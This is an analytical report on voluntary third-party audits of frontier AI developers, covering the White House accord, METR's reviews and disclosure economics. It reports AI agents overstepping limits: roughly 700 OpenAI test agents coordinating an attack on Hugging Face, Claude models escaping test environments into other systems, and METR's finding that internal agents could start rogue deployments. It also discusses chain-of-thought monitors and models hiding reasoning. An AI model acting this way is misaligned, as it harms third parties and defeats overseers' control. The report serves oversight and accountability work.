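# Voluntary third-party audits of AI developers: scope, disclosure and documentation for regulators

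## What a third-party AI audit is, and who carries one out

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body uses evidence to compare the company's claims or practices with stated criteria, and reports a conclusion. The developers discussed here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They already test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish much of what they find. Customers, insurers, legislators and others who depend on those results mostly cannot check them, partly because the details are confidential and partly because interpreting them takes expertise. Auditors check the results for them, roughly as accountants check a company's ledgers for shareholders who will never see them.

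Most third-party AI auditing has so far been voluntary, and companies, journalists and officials use "audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "external testing" for overlapping things. This now has practical consequences because six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). What they have agreed to depends a good deal on what an auditor does.

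### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The party then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it, or both.

Suppose a company claims that its new model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a dangerous virus. The audit criteria define "meaningful help", perhaps using a threshold in the company's own safety policy. The evidence might include test results, training records, usage logs and interviews with staff. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement that the claim holds, fails, holds with exceptions, or cannot be settled on the available evidence. A reader, such as an insurer deciding whether to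 write a policy, then acts on that judgement without repeating the work.

Criteria are the easiest part of an audit to leave out. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, if testers find that the model helps with three steps of a ten-step protocol, the company can call the result reassuring and a critic can call it alarming, with no agreed way to settle the disagreement. It also matters who receives the findings. A consultant may use the same methods as an auditor, but if the results go only to the chief executive in a private memo, nobody outside the company can rely on them.

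Brundage and colleagues also require that auditors of frontier AI have deep, secure access to non-public information. They define frontier AI as systems no more than about a year behind the best. They have good reasons for this requirement, including that a company may run its riskiest systems only internally, where no test of a public product would reach them. Still, it seems better to treat access as a measure of an audit's strength than as a condition for calling it an audit. An accountant who sees too few of the books has still performed an audit, but a weak one, and readers need to know that it was weak. The paper's AI Assurance Levels, four proposed grades of certainty, serve that purpose.

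### Who is checking whom

Auditors in older industries classify checks by the examiner's relationship to the company being examined. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team did in 2025 when it reviewed the company's own report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. In a second-party check, someone who does business with the company examines it for their own purposes, as when a bank sends its security staff to look over a vendor before buying an AI system. In a third-party check, the examiner is a body outside that business relationship, with no stake in how it turns out.

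An AI developer's own staff know the most about its work, but they have launch dates to meet, and colleagues who agree with one another tend to stop voicing doubts. Outsiders have fewer reasons to be lenient but usually know much less. Brundage and colleagues want third-party auditors who combine an outsider's independence with something close to an insider's knowledge. An outside auditor isn't necessarily independent, since the developer may choose the auditor, pay it and decide what it sees.

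### What an audit is not

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measuring organisations, but the narrower sense is more useful here. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the steps in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). Evaluators first decide why they are testing and define precisely what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then choose, run and debug the test. The guide does not cover how to interpret the results, which is roughly where an auditor's distinctive work begins.

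In a red-team exercise, an organization invites testers to attack its system as an adversary would, to find weaknesses. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring such agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A red team need not cover the whole system or judge whether it is good enough. An auditor would want the same findings, but would also assess whether the monitoring works as well as Anthropic has claimed.

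Certification comes after an audit, in which a certification body examines an organisation against a published standard. If the organisation conforms, the body issues a certificate that third parties can recognise without reading the auditor's working papers. Government inspectors carry out an inspection under legal powers, so the company cannot simply decline, and a bad finding can bring a penalty. Government officials who test a model because the developer agreed are not inspecting it in this sense.

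### Four hard cases

**A developer can commission capability tests from outside testers.** OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It wrote that third-party assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Such work falls under what OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls third-party assessments, which are evaluations that confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also describes assessments that "confirm" a developer's evaluations or claims.

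An auditor must be as free to refute a company's claim as to confirm it. An audit also involves more than testing, since a tester can deliver a score and leave the company to decide what it means for release. Such a test provides evidence for an audit, and becomes part of one when someone outside the company compares the result with a stated threshold and reports whether the claim holds.

In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has all the parts of an audit. METR broke the argument into separate claims, including that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks and that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. For each claim, METR asked whether the information was adequate, whether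 the analysis was rigorous and whether it agreed. It graded its objections by whether they threatened the main conclusion, and the final version of the review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Other checks were limited. METR had been able to interview only one employee by the time of writing, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. METR agreed that the risk was low. It called its work a review,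 which in this case was a limited audit of a document.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but found that the report had not established it. The claim was that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models carried very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's case was a staff survey, which METR thought was of little use for judging the overall risk, partly because its sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

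A company's claim can be true even if the company has not shown that it is. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but it would have left out the more useful finding, which concerned Anthropic's argument for its claim. An auditor's main job is to assess a company's argument, because next year's model may be more capable, and the conclusion will then depend more on arguments of the same standard.

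A third-party audit can investigate an incident after it happens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a test of hacking skill found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as a "third-party assessment".

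METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions about what the agents did and why. It does not judge OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs, and the investigators did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own account. Because the investigation did not judge anything against a claim or standard, it was high-quality fact-finding but not an audit. It could have become an audit by also testing OpenAI's planned repairs, since a company that announces a fix is making a claim that outsiders can test. METR has argued, as The Decoder reported, that fuller investigations should also ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

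ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the system an organisation uses to manage AI, including its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, and cycle of review and correction. When a certification body examines a company against the standard, there are criteria, evidence, a conclusion and readers, so the examination is an audit, and it is more regular in form than anything METR has published. The resulting certificate is good evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but weak evidence about any particular model. A certified company could still release a model that fails a dangerous-capability test, provided it had a working process for finding and handling such failures.

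### METR's view of its own role

METR has been cautious about calling its work auditing. On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes, who had recently become its head of research, published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct an impression that METR had audited GPT-4 and Claude. According to the statement, METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". Its early work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and no one had formally committed to considering its findings before releasing a model. Its access was also poor. The GPT-4 testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities) and never had the final version that OpenAI deployed.

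Much of that has changed. METR now publishes its findings, subject to agreements about confidential material. In 2026 it released summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a single pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The link to release decisions has changed less. Both Anthropic reviews described above concerned models already on the market.

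METR describes its current work as evaluations, incident investigations and "other published assessments", and does not use the word audit. That seems right for the organisation as a whole, because only some of its engagements meet the definition. A reader therefore has to check each piece of work against the definition, whatever it is called.

### The bodies that do the work

METR is one of a small group of specialist evaluators. It began inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate non-profit in December 2023. It focuses on what AI agents can do unaided and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their overseers or pursue hidden aims. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, studies whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

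Governments have also set up their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government that tests advanced models, often before release. Its American counterpart is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an advocacy role that fits poorly with testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits them with concrete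 improvements to the company's systems.

Accounting, testing and certification firms have long experience of sampling records, documenting evidence and signing opinions, but few have much experience of frontier models. Some already sell AI assurance services, including Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm whose AI services are accredited. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discussed who audits the AI auditors while she was running the firm. The question is fair, but she had a business interest in the answer.

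The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes external audits and works on standards for them. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, announced it in January 2026 alongside the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper. He told Kahn (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026) that AVERI did not intend to conduct audits itself. He expected existing firms or start-ups to do so, with teams that might combine auditors, security testers, AI safety researchers and academics. At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Its backers included the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that has a use for such audits, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

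### Three documents for three kinds of reader

An audit can produce up to three documents. The public summary is for anyone who wants to know what the auditor concluded and how far to trust it, including customers and journalists. The technical appendix gives other experts the methods, settings, data and uncertainties they need to check a finding. The regulator file is for a public authority and is usually confidential because it can contain evidence that would help a competitor or an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division, with summarised or redacted versions for the public and full reports for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

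## What "voluntary" means, and what a refusal tells us

Anthropic could have kept its sabotage report from METR, and OpenAI could have left the investigation of the Hugging Face attack to its own staff. In either case, few outsiders would have known that the company had turned an auditor away. How much outsiders can infer from a refusal depends on how much the company stood to lose by agreeing, and on whether they know it had the chance to agree.

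After agreeing to an audit, a company also decides how much to show the auditor, whether to stay to the end and often what the auditor may publish. A contract can bind it on one of these decisions but not the others. Voluntary audits can therefore differ a great deal in how easily the company can escape a bad result.

### Degrees of voluntariness

A one-off invitation is the least binding kind of voluntary arrangement. METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 of the AI agents that developers use internally was one. The US government made a similar offer in a 2026 executive order, described in Wiley's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Developers can give the government access to certain advanced models before release, to strengthen national cybersecurity. A company that declines an invitation breaks no promise and may never have to explain why.

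Outsiders can hold a company to a public pledge. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including one to have both insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws. The commitments were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Companies kept them unevenly. The September 2026 pledges to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly an employee's access, are also public pledges. A company usually writes its own pledge and can word it so loosely that nothing would clearly break it.

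When several companies sign the same accord, readers can compare them and see which companies did not sign. If the accord carries no penalties, a signatory that does nothing suffers only some damage to its reputation.

A code of practice can be voluntary and still have legal weight. A developer may decline to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, but it must then find another way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Refusing therefore means extra work, mostly legal. Meta refused in July 2025, saying publicly that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

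When a company commissions an audit early because a law will soon require one, only the timing is voluntary. The company learns what would make it fail the required audit while it can still fix the problems privately. An early audit is weak evidence of goodwill, but it can be as useful to readers as one done out of conscience.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (The White House's later statements list SpaceX in xAI's place.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including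 a page for signatures. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign, and the document doesn't show whether they declined or were never invited.

The text, which bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives them nearly in full:

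1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
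4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own.

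The external auditor is to judge whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to read one in every hundred of its agents' actions, and the monitor does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. A demanding auditor would also ask whether one in a hundred is enough, but the accord does not require anyone to ask. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose, since it would let a company hire a firm that only runs tests.

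The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan lists five commitments from the White House's statement on the meeting:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
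| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The last of these is less firm than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the committee meeting.

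Oddly, companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle their internal standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. The controls must monitor models around "critical areas", but nobody has yet fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Hiring first has some merit, because an experienced auditor can warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard will later be partly judging its own work.

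The accord also has no penalties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding", which has much the same effect in practice. Even so, in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

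There is also no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, spend two years negotiating access and still have met the deadline. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence, but the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the layers requires a company to publish the findings or even the auditor's name.

The accord is still more useful than an invitation because six competitors have publicly accepted the same task with the same deadline. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. If a company declines to answer, its refusal will be public and can be compared with the other five companies' responses.

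### Why a company might agree

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives directly. They can look at what happened shortly before it agreed, and at who stood to gain.

The timing of the accord fits a concern for public trust. The companies signed nine days after the close of a Reuters/Ipsos poll, held from 17 to 20 September, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures alongside the rogue-agent incidents and local opposition to data centres, a political problem for Republicans before the November elections. But the president had his own reasons for wanting a ceremony, and the poll doesn't show that an audit would relieve the public's worry.

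Investors have reason to care about legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market flotation warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An audit could help a company show a court or an investor that it took reasonable care. But if the auditor records a weakness and the company is slow to fix it, a plaintiff's lawyers may later obtain the record and use it to argue that the company was careless. Duball also relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. A company with emails like that might not want an auditor's file as well. Legal risk therefore encourages careful companies to seek an audit but may deter careless ones.

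The case for audits relies heavily on pressure from customers and insurers, but there is much less evidence of that pressure. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to spread audits. All three could work. For example, an insurer could charge unaudited developers more, and a government department could refuse to buy from them. So far the best sign of demand from insurers is that the AI Underwriting Company helps to fund AVERI, the institute that Brundage runs, but this doesn't show that any developer has paid a higher premium for lacking an audit.

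Customers also have a narrower interest than the public does. A bank that buys an AI system wants to know whether the system will leak account details. It has much less reason to pay for assurance that the developer won't lose control of agents in the developer's own data centres, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, made a similar point about developers when he told NPR that their costs "are borne by the American people". He concluded that only liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. That seems too strong, since publicity has already led to some audits, but he is right that markets alone will produce too few audits of risks that fall mostly on other people.

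Companies may also be preparing for a law. The 2023 commitments were explicitly a bridge to regulation, and the 2026 accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". A federal law is a distant prospect because Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse, but some states have gone further. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that regulators and courts often borrow from voluntary standards. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in the claim, but if the claim is right, a company that helps to write the voluntary standard is also helping to write the later law. A company might also agree to audits in the hope of preventing a law altogether. Outsiders can't tell which motive a company has from its decision to sign, because either one would lead it to do so.

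A company that expects a good result has a simpler reason: it wants people to know. Two economists based an argument on this motive that, if it held in practice, would make compulsory disclosure unnecessary.

### How silence can become bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that companies with good news can push all the others into disclosing too. Applied to audits, the argument has five premises:

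1. Each company knows its own quality.
2. Everyone else knows that it knows.
3. Proving its quality to outsiders costs the company nothing.
4. A company can stay silent but can't lie, because readers can verify whatever it discloses.
5. Readers value a silent company at the average quality of all the companies that stay silent, and every company wants the highest value it can get.

Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all of them stay silent, readers value each one at 50. A company whose quality is 80 can gain 30 points by publishing its result, and every company above 50 gains something. Once these companies have published, the silent ones are those between 0 and 50, and readers value them at 25. Every company between 25 and 50 then gains by publishing, which lowers the value readers assign to the remaining silent companies to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on.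 In the end, only a company at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer that a silent company has the lowest quality.

Economists call this unravelling. Each company publishes because slightly better companies already have, and it doesn't want readers to mistake it for one of the worse ones. This requires neither naturally honest companies nor threats from a regulator.

### When silence is safe

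The argument fails if disclosure is expensive. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) analyzes this case. AI audits certainly cost money, because engineers have to set up secure access, researchers have to answer questions, and lawyers have to read drafts. The company also takes some risk that secrets will leak.

Say that the audit costs 10 points of value. There is then a cutoff, $t$, below which companies stay silent. The silent companies lie between 0 and $t$, so readers value them at $t/2$. A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way: it gets $t - 10$ if it pays for the audit and $t/2$ if it stays silent. So

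$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad t = 20.$$

When an audit costs 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and readers value them at 10. A company worth 30 chooses an audit because it nets 20, while a company worth 15 stays silent because an audit would net it only 5. The cutoff is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 no company discloses anything. At a cost of 10, readers can infer that a silent company is in the bottom fifth. If audits cost less, readers would value silent companies even lower.

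Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found a more serious problem. Even when disclosure is free and readers are perfectly rational, they may not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose, since it may never have been audited. A company with a bad result can then hide among the companies that have no result.

Take 1,000 companies, again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let half of them never have had the chance to disclose. These 500 are silent whatever their quality, and they average 50. The other 500 companies have five at each point on the scale, so $5t$ of them fall below the cutoff and choose silence, with an average of $t/2$. Readers value a silent company at the average of the whole silent group. With no cost, a company at the cutoff is indifferent when its own quality equals that average:

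$$t = \frac{500 \times 50 + 5t \times t/2}{500 + 5t}$$

Multiplying out gives $t^2 + 200t - 10{,}000 = 0$, and the positive solution is $t = 100(\sqrt{2} - 1)$, or about 41.

About 707 companies are now silent, and roughly 207 of them are hiding a result. Readers value every silent company at 41, which is the group's actual average quality. This overvalues a company whose quality is 5 and undervalues a company at 90 that never had the chance to disclose.

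The two problems can also occur together. If half the companies never had the chance and the rest must pay 10, the cutoff rises to about 52.

| Situation | Companies with a choice stay silent if they are | Readers value silence at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cost, every company has the chance | at 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 10, every company has the chance | below 20 | 10 |
| No cost, half never had the chance | below about 41 | about 41 |
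| Cost of 10, half never had the chance | below about 52 | about 42 |

When disclosure is free, the cutoff for any share $p$ of companies without the chance is $100\sqrt{p}/(1+\sqrt{p})$, which falls slowly as $p$ shrinks. If one company in ten lacked the chance, companies below about 24 would still stay silent, and if one in a hundred lacked it, companies below about 9 would. Even a little doubt about who had the chance lets the worst companies pass for ones that lacked it.

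Real readers may be more trusting than the ones in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory disclosure game. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the other players' guesses at the withheld numbers were too high on average, unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes. People reading about AI audits get very little such feedback, because there have been few audits and an undisclosed problem may take years to surface.

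The models also rank all companies on a single scale and assume that they face the same cost, and AI developers don't quite fit those assumptions. One developer might refuse an audit because its safeguards are poor, another because it is unusually strict about who can access its AI systems. Before treating a refusal as evidence of bad safety, a reader needs some reason to think that the company's costs were ordinary.

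### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is a good test of these ideas because four competing companies took part and METR described its terms candidly. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

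Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

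METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

Any company could leave the pilot, for any reason and without an announcement, until it approved the first piece of non-public information for the report. When a developer such as xAI is missing from the list of participants, readers can't tell whether METR never approached it, it declined, or it joined and then left. Dye's model describes this situation, which METR created here by agreement. As in the model, a company could learn its result before choosing whether to disclose it. The private report came before the company's approval, so a company could join,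 read METR's findings, and then decide whether to remain a participant.

There is no evidence that any company did this. The four that stayed also accepted a fairly unflattering conclusion about their own agents, which doesn't fit the idea that only companies with good news will disclose. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so both the good and bad news applied to the four as a group. In Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, the best company discloses first because it has the most to gain, and its disclosure puts pressure on the next best to follow. A company with excellent safeguards had little to gain over its rivals from METR's public report, so it had little reason to start that chain of disclosures.

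METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It says that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this influenced the silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. This is a defensible choice for a first attempt. No template existed, the companies were giving outside evaluators more than they had before, and a stricter offer might have attracted one participant or none. But under this design, nobody should draw conclusions from a company's absence.

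Meta's record is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a refusal. In 2025 Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's code, but seven months later it gave METR access to its internal models. Meta had objected to a particular set of legal terms, not to outside scrutiny in general, and METR's terms were easier to accept.

METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and two small changes would make a company's absence more informative. METR could publish the name of every company it invites, which would remove most of the doubt about who had the chance to take part. It could also allow silent withdrawal only until a company receives its private report, and announce any withdrawal after that. Companies could still decline, but they could no longer see their results and then withdraw silently. Some might decline at the outset because of this, so METR would have to judge whether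 clearer incentives justified a smaller group.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, suggests that the problem can persist even when a law requires disclosure. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

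The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions that people have reached. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. A company whose recruiters see a score and then read the application may conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

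For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The researchers could not say that the other 373 had broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, some may have used one and decided that it fell outside the definition, and some may have been ignoring their obligations. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers call "null compliance." Because a missing report is not evidence of a violation, job applicants and journalists can do little with it.

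Auditors under this law calculate an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the audits that employers posted reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because employers with good results published them while employers with bad results decided that the law didn't cover them, or because most of the tools were fair. The study can't separate the two explanations.

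The formula for free disclosure implies that if nine in ten employers had nothing to audit, those with a result below about 49 out of 100 would stay silent. Readers would be right to treat a silent employer as almost average, so an employer with a poor result could hide easily. The law's small fines do little to change this, because an inspector would first have to prove that the law covered the employer's tool.

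The city could have avoided much of the difficulty by requiring every employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool the law covers. An employer with a bad audit result would then have to publish it or sign a false statement, which an inspector could check.

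## Setting the scope without excessive burden

An AI developer that volunteers for an audit can negotiate its scope: the models, systems, practices, dates and questions that the auditor will examine. This usually gives the developer even more control over what the audit covers than New York's employers have under the bias law. The developer can then get a good result either by being safe or by agreeing only to questions it expects to answer well. But nobody could finish an audit with unlimited scope, and engineers who spend the year answering an auditor's questions have less time to fix what the auditor finds.

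### Choosing what to examine

The company and the auditor first have to choose whether to audit a model, a product or the whole organisation. A model is the trained network. A product adds instructions, filters, monitoring and tools such as a web browser. The organisation also includes the models it never releases, the computers it trains them on and the people who decide what to release. Testing a model can show that it is able to write working attack code, but not whether the product's filters would block a request for that code or whether managers would postpone a launch because of the result.

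Setting the scope also means choosing which risks to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, because they want auditors to concentrate on harms traceable to a company's action or inaction.

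The choice of criteria can narrow an audit's scope without anyone noticing. An auditor who judges a company only against its own safety policy checks only what the company chose to promise. Brundage and colleagues found that leading developers' policies fully covered information security but only partly covered emotional dependence and similar harms. California's and New York's frontier AI laws didn't cover those harms at all. A company could therefore pass an audit against its own policy and both laws while running a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

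Dates matter because models and safeguards change from month to month, and a company that picks the dates can leave out a bad month.

An audit with a very narrow scope can still be useful. METR (2025) reviewed one set of experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could exceed the danger thresholds in the company's own safety policy. METR examined the method and results and made 17 recommendations. The scope was "intentionally narrow", and OpenAI's guidelines specified which recommendations fell within it. This focus suited the threat because a company can't filter or monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But the review covers only how well OpenAI tested for one danger, so readers can't tell from it whether releasing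 the model was wise.

Finally, the parties have to decide who may widen the scope once work has begun. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have that freedom, because an important problem may come to light only halfway through. An embedded evaluator could follow such a lead without a new negotiation. Companies understandably fear open-ended access, which can mean open-ended costs. A contract could give the auditor a fixed number of extra days to follow leads, plus the right to publish a list of anything the company refused to let it examine. Publishing that list would do the company almost no harm unless it had refused something important.

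### Judging a company by one component

Suppose an auditor tests a company's public chatbot for a month and finds that it reliably refuses to help with hacking. The auditor may be right about the chatbot, but an insurer who applies the finding to the whole company could be badly wrong. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified version, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

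The system an auditor examines may be the developer's best-behaved one. Developers keep many versions of their models, including internal ones with fewer filters and wider permissions than the public product. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even a thorough audit of OpenAI's products would have missed that prototype.

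A company can also change a system after the test, even if the model stays the same. Engineers might add a tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. The auditor's finding then describes a configuration that is no longer in use.

Testing components separately can make an audit too lenient or too harsh. A model might refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but answer it in harmless-looking pieces across ten. A company may also keep the risk from a worrying model low by putting strong controls around it.

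The last error concerns security, where a company may protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor praised.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits best support confident judgments at the level of the whole company. They still allow narrower audits if the auditor relates the findings to the company as a whole. One way to do this with fairly little work is to begin every audit with an inventory of the company's systems. If a company lists 40 systems and the auditor tests two, readers can see how much the conclusion leaves out and ask why the auditor chose those two.

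### Materiality

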